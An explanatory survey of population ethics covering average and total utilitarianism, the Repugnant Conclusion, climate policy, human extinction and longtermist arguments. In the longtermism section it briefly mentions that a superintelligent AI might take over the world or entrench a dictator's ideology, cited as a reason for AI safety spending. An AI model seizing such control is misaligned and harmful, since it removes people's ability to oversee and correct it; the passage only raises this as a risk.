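Average utilitarianism favours adding the 2,000 poor lives when the background population's welfare level is 0, and the 10 excellent lives when it is 50. The ranking switches at a level of about 0.5. Total utilitarianism favours the 2,000 in both cases because they add 2,000 units of welfare, while the 10 add 1,000.

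If the excellent lives are above the average welfare of the existing population, average utilitarianism can favour adding the poor lives, at welfare level e, only when that average is below e. Otherwise, adding the excellent lives raises the average and adding the poor lives doesn't.

Sometimes only average utilitarianism recommends the repugnant choice. In an example from Spears and Budolfson, ten people exist at −10, and the options are to add ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. Average utilitarianism favours adding the 10,000, because they raise the average to about −0.01, while the ten raise it only to −0.5. Total utilitarianism favours the ten, who add 90 units of welfare instead of 0.01. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, make the same point with added lives at exactly zero, which raise the average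 although they are worth nothing to the people who live them.

### Large backgrounds

Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, explain why the background has this effect. Suppose it contains N people with an average welfare of c, and the choice adds n people with an average of x. The new average is

(Nc + nx)/(N + n) = c + n(x − c)/(N + n).

The numerator n(x − c) is the value that critical-level utilitarianism assigns to the added people when its critical level is c. The denominator varies between options only because n does, and this hardly matters if N is much larger than n. So with a large enough background population, average utilitarianism ranks additions as critical-level utilitarianism does when the critical level is the background average.

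Tarsney and Thomas also calculate how large is large enough. Suppose the critical-level view gives additions X and Y the values V(X) and V(Y), with X the better, and their sizes are n(X) and n(Y). Average utilitarianism agrees whenever

N > [n(X)V(Y) − n(Y)V(X)] / [V(X) − V(Y)].

If the background population has a welfare level of 0, the 2,000 people at 1 have a value of 2,000 and the 10 people at 100 have a value of 1,000. The threshold is a background population of 1,980 people, far fewer than the million in the example.

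With a background population at 50, average utilitarianism leads to the Sadistic Conclusion instead, since adding 100 people at −100 lowers the average less than adding 2,000 people at 1. Average utilitarianism has the drawbacks of either a zero or a positive critical level, depending on the background. An additive theory with real-number values, such as total utilitarianism, has only one of these problems. Tarsney and Thomas find the results for additions nearly as counterintuitive as the original conclusions, though they allow that others may not.

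Other theories that don't simply add up the value of separate lives behave similarly under certain conditions:

- **Variable-value views** multiply average welfare, or an increasing function of it, by a function of population size that rises ever more slowly towards a limit. They approach the same critical-level view as average utilitarianism. No single threshold covers them all, because the size function can stay almost straight up to any population one likes.
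- **Egalitarian views** that subtract a penalty for inequality approach an additive view if the penalty varies smoothly with the distribution of welfare and the background keeps the same distribution as it grows.
- **Rank-discounted views** give less weight to people who rank higher in welfare. If the weights level off above zero, these views approach total utilitarianism, provided that no added person is worse off than everyone in the background. If the weights shrink geometrically towards zero, the views approach one that gives absolute priority to the worse-off.

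Geometric discounting avoids the repugnant result for additions. But it also implies that adding one superb life, slightly worse than the best in the background population, can make things so much worse that no number of even better lives would make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and think it is crazy.

Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 100 billion were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. Most wild animals die young, so their average welfare is probably near zero and may be negative. If animals count, average utilitarianism is therefore close to total utilitarianism in practice. Counting only humans leaves a background population of about 100 billion past people, whose average welfare could well be above that of a life barely worth living.

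An average utilitarian might instead count only people whom present choices can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that two people who both follow this rule can then produce an outcome that is worse by both their standards. Suppose Ann must create either one person with welfare 0, who will be dead before Ben chooses, or one person with welfare −1, who will still be alive. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, for an average of 3 by Ann's count. If she creates the person at −1, Ben creates the three at 5 because they raise the average more, and it comes to 3.5. Ann therefore creates the person at −1, although she and Ben would both have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

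### Calibrating variable-value views

Variable-value views are meant to combine the advantages of total and average utilitarianism. On these views, the number of people matters in small populations, but there is a limit to how much value it can add. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, ask how quickly the value of extra lives can fall. They compare separate populations, as Parfit did, so their argument doesn't depend on the broader definition.

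Their weak addition principle applies only to lives that are excellent by the standards of rich countries today. Under the principle, adding such a life to any realistic world population, without making anyone else worse off, must not make that population worse. They set the benchmark at the 97.5th percentile of lifetime welfare in the current global population, roughly where they place a professor in a developed country. They also assume a future so long and prosperous that average lifetime welfare over all of history is above the professor's. Adding the professor then lowers the average, so satisfying the principle requires giving some weight to population size, even in a population of trillions.

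The argument is modelled on the economist Matthew Rabin's result about risk aversion. Someone who maximises expected utility and always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. In both arguments, judgements about small changes restrict how a curve can bend, which has surprising consequences for large changes.

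Suppose a population's value is its average welfare times f(N), where f rises with size but never gets steeper. Set the welfare of the added life at 1, and let the average be γ in a population of 10 trillion. Adding the life does not make things worse only if

f(N + 1)/f(N) ≥ γ(N + 1)/(γN + 1).

One more person must therefore raise f by at least about (1 − 1/γ)/N times its current value. Since f is at least as steep at every smaller size, its value at 10 billion is at most about 1 − 0.999(1 − 1/γ) times its value at 10 trillion.

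| Average welfare relative to the added life (γ) | 10 trillion lives at any positive level x are better than 10 billion at about |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2x |
| 10 | 9.9x |
| 100 | 91x |

Spears and Stefánsson round the last figure to 100. Under total utilitarianism it would be nearly 1,000. They call the results striking even when γ is small. But preferring 10 trillion lives at welfare level 1 to 10 billion lives at level 2 is not Parfit's conclusion, because lives at level 2 are not excellent. The result is repugnant only if γ is large.

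They also calibrate a rank-discounted view, on which the person ranked r from the bottom has weight βʳ. About 182 million people are better off than the professor. Even if those people are only 1.0001 times as well off, β must exceed 0.99999995 for the addition not to make things worse. At that value, 1,025,864 people at 0.01 are better than 100 people at 100, which is close to the million that total utilitarianism requires.

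But a hundred people is far fewer than Parfit's ten billion. With the same β, no number of people at 0.01 outranks a population of more than 2,000 at 100. Spears and Stefánsson left future people out of this calculation, and including them makes the result much stronger. If 5 trillion people were twice as well off as the professor, β would have to be so close to 1 that about 1.1 trillion people at 1 would outrank ten billion at 100.

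Their other example multiplies average welfare by Nᵅ. If average welfare is three times the professor's, α must be at least 0.67, and about 32 million people at 0.1 outrank 1,000 at 100. If it is five times the professor's, α must be at least 0.8, and about 5.6 million are enough. This example is less useful because Nᵅ grows without limit when α is positive, so the formula implies Parfit's original conclusion and can't represent views that avoid it.

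A variable-value theorist can avoid this conclusion by accepting that adding the happy professor makes the world worse, or by doubting that the future will be so good. Spears and Stefánsson find the first option very implausible. They concede that readers who choose the second can treat the paper's results as conditional on the future being that good.

### Does shared repugnance excuse every theory?

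Spears and Budolfson's argument depends on the claim that if implying Parfit's conclusion is enough to disqualify a theory, then so is implying a conclusion that differs only in adding people to a population that already exists. They argue that every plausible theory implies some conclusion of this second kind. So if at least one plausible theory is adequate, implying Parfit's conclusion can't be enough to disqualify a theory.

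A critic can reject the conditional claim because Parfit compared whole populations. For average utilitarianism to favour adding lives at welfare level 1 over adding ten billion at 100, the background population at zero must exceed 990 billion people. The excellent lives would then make up less than 1 per cent of the world's population, so that world would look nothing like A. Spears and Budolfson reply that people have lived before every policy choice, and that the existence of dead people does not affect whether it is repugnant to create poor lives instead of excellent ones. The economist Partha Dasgupta goes further and dismisses choices without a background population as "Genesis problems" that nobody faces.

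This reply is persuasive to anyone who thinks the welfare of ancient people is irrelevant to what we should do now. But average utilitarians deny that, and someone who finds their denial absurd can reject average utilitarianism without mentioning repugnance. The calibration argument avoids this dispute but relies on predictions about the future.

A theory also seems less objectionable if it implies a repugnant result with only some background populations rather than all of them. Spears and Stefánsson answer that a theory that would trade many excellent populations for larger, barely happy ones will still strike people as repugnant, even if it wouldn't trade every one. Budolfson and Spears add that the source of the repugnance may be any large sacrifice of quality for quantity, which every plausible theory sometimes recommends. They extend the charge to lexical views, on which one more minute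 of opera for one person could outweigh sparing everyone else a lifetime of severe intestinal pain.

These replies support claim 1 of the 2021 statement, since they make it hard to demand a theory with no repugnant implications. They don't support Spears and Budolfson's stronger claim that the Repugnant Conclusion offers no guidance in choosing a theory. Even if every theory has repugnant implications, we can still compare how often theories favour the poor lives and how much sacrifice they require for them.

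Like the impossibility theorems, the argument is compatible with either doubting every theory or concluding, as Spears and Budolfson do, that avoiding repugnance is an unreasonable requirement. Which response is more reasonable depends on whether one is more confident that some complete ranking is correct or that the repugnant choices are wrong.

No paper devoted to rebutting the argument seems to have been published by 2026. Tarsney and Thomas develop its mathematics, but they present their results mainly as showing what the theories imply in practice, and only secondarily as an objection to the theories. In *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (2021), written several months after Spears and Budolfson's paper came out, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga still count avoiding the repugnant and sadistic conclusions among the field's "well-established desiderata".

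## Practical choices: climate policy and human extinction

Some signers reach claim 1 by a practical argument. Even if a theory implies the Repugnant Conclusion, Zuber and colleagues write, it "need not entail any repugnant recommendations in practice". Parfit's comparison puts no limit on the size of Z, and a population as large as the comparison requires may never be possible. Among the options people really have, theories that imply the conclusion may give the same recommendations as theories that avoid it. Zuber and colleagues add that realistic cases may deserve more weight than impossible ones when we decide which theory to accept. The argument depends on what people can actually choose, and the signers support it by citing work on climate policy.

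### Why rival theories may agree about the climate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change once asked whether society should promote total or average wellbeing, and warned that the answer would make "a great difference" to its conclusions. Broome had raised the same concern. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears reply that theories of population ethics may all favour the same policy.

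Budolfson and Spears explain that the options are "bounded and coarse". They are bounded because politics limits how fast a country can cut emissions, and coarse because governments choose between broad programmes rather than finely graded ones. Suppose the ideal carbon tax is $100 a tonne under average utilitarianism and $200 under total utilitarianism, but no government can get more than $50 through its legislature. If every step towards the ideal is an improvement under each theory, $50 is the best feasible tax under both. Economists call this a corner solution because the best option lies at the edge of what is feasible.

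In *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy* (2017), Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues compared average utilitarianism with a discounted form of total utilitarianism in a standard model of the climate and economy. They concluded that the way society values future population "importantly determines mitigation decisions". Budolfson and Spears, who both worked on that study, nevertheless cite it as evidence of agreement, because under both theories the best policy was more ambitious than current policy and probably more ambitious than politics allows. These readings are compatible, since the theories can disagree about the ideal tax and still agree that the present one is too low. But the agreement lasts only while the highest politically feasible tax is below both ideals. If a tax of $150 became feasible in the example, average utilitarianism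 would recommend $100 and total utilitarianism $150.

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears acknowledge other limits. A politician who has to trade off climate policy against health care needs to know how much worse 95 per cent decarbonisation is than 100 per cent, and the theories may disagree about that. Total and average utilitarianism could also give very different advice about animals, because natural selection may keep the average welfare of a species within a narrow range while its numbers rise and fall.

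Population size might also seem to matter because more people emit more carbon. Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Population Ethics and the Prospects for Fertility Policy as Climate Mitigation Policy*, argue that fertility policy would work too slowly to help. High-fertility countries have more young girls than adult women, so the number of mothers will grow for decades even if each has fewer children. Demographers call this population momentum. Budolfson and Spears illustrate it with United Nations projections for 2050:

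- On the most likely path, the world would have about 10 billion people.
- If fertility and mortality had moved to replacement levels at once, it would have about 9 billion, and emissions would be only about 10 per cent lower.

No government could bring about such a sudden change, and many climate scientists want emissions to be close to zero by then. Even the effect of coercion is uncertain. China's fertility rate fell from around 6 children per woman in 1970 to below 4 in 1980, before the one-child policy began.

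Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2023), in *Is Less Really More?*, reach a similar result for the longer run. Emissions per person should have fallen a long way by the time a change in population growth had much effect on population size. The extra warming from a larger population would therefore be small compared with the effect on productivity. If humanity eventually removes more carbon than it emits, a larger population might not cause extra warming at all. Two of the paper's authors, Spears and Michael Geruso, later wrote *After the Spike* (2025), which argues against letting the world's population shrink.

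These findings make it less urgent to value population size when setting climate policy. They don't show that the theories agree about population size, though Budolfson and Spears think the disagreement is smaller than it looks. If future people will be better off than past people, the theories can agree, because average utilitarianism can also favour a larger future population whose members are slightly worse off. Suppose 100 billion past people had an average welfare of 2, and the future will contain 100 billion people at 10. The average over all of history is then 6. If the future instead contains 300 billion people at 9, the average is 7.25.

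### Theories for a limited range of populations

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears also suggest restricting the principles of population ethics to populations that could matter in practice. Many theories value a population of n people at

g(n) × (average welfare − a),

where a is a critical level, possibly zero. With a at zero, total utilitarianism makes g proportional to n, and average utilitarianism makes it constant. One can let g rise in proportion to n up to some enormous population size and leave its shape beyond that point unspecified. The theory then agrees with total utilitarianism in every practical case without implying the Repugnant Conclusion, which concerns populations of any size.

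This deals with the impossibility theorems better than with the intuition about A and Z. One limit the three authors mention is 10⁵⁸, Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated human lives a superintelligence could create. Suppose Z has 2 trillion lives at welfare 1 and A has ten billion at welfare 100. Z is far below this limit and has the larger total, so the restricted theory still ranks it above A. A lower limit would exclude the comparison, but only if no such population could ever exist.

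### Whether humanity continues

Population theories agree about the climate largely because warming makes people worse off. They are less likely to agree about human extinction, which also determines whether most future people will exist. Broome saw that this problem could arise within climate policy, because a small chance of catastrophe may account for much of the expected harm from climate change, and the loss of population may account for much of what makes a catastrophe bad.

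Suppose that humanity's survival would add 1 trillion lives at welfare 5.

| View | Value of the added lives |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | A gain of 5 trillion |
| Critical level of 10 | A loss of 5 trillion |
| Average utilitarianism, average so far 3 | An improvement |
| Average utilitarianism, average so far 8 | A change for the worse |
| Typical person-affecting view | No reason for or against survival |

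If 100 billion people have lived so far, survival would raise average welfare to about 4.8 if the average has been 3, or lower it to about 5.3 if the average has been 8. The views would disagree less if future lives were better. At a welfare level of 50, the added lives would count as a gain on every view in the table except the person-affecting one.

Extinction would also harm the people alive at the time. If each of 8 billion people lost 3 units of welfare, the total loss would be 24 billion. That gives a person-affecting theorist a strong reason to prevent extinction, but the loss under total utilitarianism is about 200 times as large. With a critical level of 10, extinction would avoid a loss of 5 trillion, which is far more than the 24 billion lost by people alive at the time.

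Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears try to extend the climate argument to this case. Extra spending on asteroid deflection may achieve little compared with economic growth, technical progress and human development, which might also make catastrophic wars and pandemics less likely. Average utilitarians would then support development because it raises average welfare, and total utilitarians would support it because it also promotes survival. This is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence if the best way to improve lives were also the best way to prevent extinction. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) cite a similar worry about a "surprising and suspicious convergence" when they doubt that distributing bednets is the best way to improve the far future.

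Even theories that both favour survival may disagree about how important it is. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people have welfare 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. Average utilitarianism favours the first option no matter how many people the second would create. A large background population reverses this. If another 10¹⁵ individuals have lived with an average welfare of zero, creating 1 trillion people at 1.5 raises the overall average about 150 times as much as improving the ten billion lives does.

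Rival theories can therefore disagree in practice. But their disagreement about extinction doesn't show that total utilitarianism recommends anything repugnant, because nobody has to make excellent lives worse to save humanity. Many people would be less disturbed by saving humanity than by welcoming extinction on the grounds that future lives would be only moderately good.

### What longtermism needs from population ethics

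Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, the editors of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), define longtermism as roughly the view that making the long-run future go better is one of the most important moral tasks we now face. Tarsney and Thomas list Beckstead, Greaves, MacAskill and Ord among its recent proponents, and all four signed the 2021 statement, as did Tarsney. The statement removes one ground for dismissing total utilitarianism, which supports a simple argument for longtermism, but it endorses neither view.

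Greaves and MacAskill begin with a simple argument. If 10¹⁴ people will live in the future, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives in expectation. They compare several ways of spending $100 with spending it on malaria bednets, which saves about 0.025 lives in the near future. The results depend on the expected number of future beings, and they use three estimates of that number.

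| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future beings | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 lives | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making superintelligent AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With the lowest estimate, only spending on AI does more good than spending on bednets. That estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century. Even this adds up to 100 trillion lives, 50 times as many as in the Z with 2 trillion people. A signer who accepts such estimates can't easily argue that Z is too large ever to exist, but can still say that nobody today has to choose between a future like A and a future like Z.

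Longtermism does not require the Repugnant Conclusion, because someone can value a long future of excellent lives without thinking that a large enough number of barely good lives would be better. Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on total utilitarianism or another controversial theory, so they also argue for improving the lives of future people who will exist anyway. Their main example is artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly every domain. Such a system might take over the world, or a dictator might use one to entrench an ideology permanently. A vast population could exist under either regime, and its welfare would depend on the system's goals.

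Suppose that 1 trillion people will exist whatever we do, and we can raise each person's welfare from 5 to 6. This is a gain of 1 trillion under total utilitarianism and under a critical-level view with any critical level. Average welfare rises too. The change is also an improvement under "wide" person-affecting views, which match the people in one outcome with those in the other and compare each pair. It isn't an improvement under "narrow" views if our choice changes which people exist, because those views treat populations with different members as incomparable. Greaves and MacAskill find narrow views implausible for that reason.

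This argument depends less on population ethics than on uncertain estimates about AI. Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They assume that there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century and that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. The argument also assumes that the future population would have welfare. If AI systems that felt nothing replaced humanity, the outcome would still be extinction, and the theories would disagree again.

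Longtermism depends more on the assumption that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs. Greaves and MacAskill say that their argument would fail if future welfare were discounted at even a modest rate. At 1 per cent a year, welfare a thousand years from now would count less than a twenty-thousandth as much as welfare today.

### MacAskill's treatment of the conclusion

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill goes further than the statement and leans towards accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, Schliesser (2023) quotes him as saying that population ethics has shaped his worldview more than any other field Parfit opened up. But MacAskill allows for uncertainty about which theory is right. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review for *Utilitas*, Plant (2023) points out that the view he ends up with technically has a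 "low but positive critical level".

If that level were 1, the trillion lives at welfare 5 would still count as a gain of 4 trillion. No number of lives at welfare 1 could outrank a population of excellent lives, though enough lives at welfare 2 could. MacAskill's practical case for a large future therefore doesn't depend on the strict form of Parfit's conclusion, but it allows very similar trade-offs.

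Hyde (2023) objects that MacAskill joined over two dozen others in announcing that entailing the Repugnant Conclusion should not count as an inadequacy in a theory. Barely a year later, according to Hyde, MacAskill's book gave only one reason for this, that the premises leading to the conclusion are close to indisputable. Hyde's summary overstates the 2021 statement, since claim 1 allows the conclusion to count against a theory. And if the premises are close to indisputable, one reason is enough. A better objection would question whether they are, since many philosophers reject one of them.

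### Critics of longtermist population ethics

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* (2021) that longtermism assumes total utilitarianism, which most moral philosophers don't hold. Torres also objected to treating a tiny reduction in risk as equivalent to saving thousands of people. Longtermists reply that Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also appeals to obligations to past generations and to virtue, and that Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, which is not tiny. Greaves and MacAskill drop the assumption of total utilitarianism later in their paper. So longtermism can have other foundations, but Torres is right that the astronomical value of preventing extinction comes mostly from counting the lives of people who would otherwise never exist.

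*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a review on the philosopher Rupert Read's website, criticizes MacAskill for combining a "philosophically dubious" belief in the value of larger populations with an outdated faith in economic growth. One can accept either idea without the other. MacAskill values a larger population only if its members are sufficiently well off, so on his own view, evidence that growth will ruin the environment would count against increasing the population.

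In *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023), traces both MacAskill's longtermism and Parfit's conclusion to a misunderstanding of utilitarianism. He holds that utilitarianism is a political philosophy about distributing a community's resources, and that utility is a theoretical construct rather than a quantity in people's heads that anyone can measure and add up. This is a serious objection to calculating the total welfare of a trillion people. It is a weaker objection to the Repugnant Conclusion, since Arrhenius's conditions rely on comparing how well off people are, without adding up their welfare. A theory of distribution also doesn't explain how a community should choose between policies that lead to different numbers of people.

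In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a *Boston Review* essay, Setiya questions whether the loss of future people makes extinction so much worse than other disasters. City Journal summarises him as arguing that it is natural to think killing 99 per cent of the world's population would be almost as bad as killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the difference is 80 million deaths. MacAskill thinks extinction would be much worse because it would also prevent all future lives.

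This dispute involves what Broome calls the intuition of neutrality, that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears argue against it. Suppose we could add a million people at welfare level 1 or a million at level 90. If both additions are neutral, both resulting worlds are exactly as good as the present one, and so as good as each other. But creating the people at level 90 is surely better. One can reply that the worlds with added people are incomparable with the present one rather than equally good, but Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears think this is not enough to save the intuition.

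Plant objects that MacAskill dismisses neutrality too quickly. A 2019 survey by Spears gives MacAskill some support, since only a minority of respondents accepted the related asymmetry, the view that we have reasons not to create miserable people but no reasons to create happy ones. But surveys can't settle whether neutrality is true, and the argument about welfare levels 1 and 90 doesn't show that extinction would be bad. A critical-level theorist can agree that adding people at 90 is better than adding people at 1 and still think that adding people at 1 makes things worse.

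Even a total utilitarian might agree with Setiya about the 99 per cent, depending on how populations recover. If the survivors' descendants soon return to 8 billion, only extinction prevents most future lives, but if the population stays at 80 million, the disaster also prevents about 99 per cent of them. In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Alexandrie and Maya Eden find that the total utilitarian argument for putting extinction first depends on assumptions of this kind. If populations don't recover, saving lives today can also increase the size of every later generation.

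Magnus Vinding raises a different objection in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, which is that MacAskill's book doesn't ask whether happy lives can outweigh miserable ones. Suppose that 990 billion of the trillion future people have a welfare of 5 and the other 10 billion have a welfare of −100. A total utilitarian would still count survival as a gain of 3.95 trillion, but someone who thinks nothing can make up for extreme suffering would count it as a loss. Greaves and MacAskill reply that making AI safer would be worthwhile even if humanity's future were bad on balance, because it could make that future less bad. With this reply they defend longtermism but give up the claim that preventing extinction is good.
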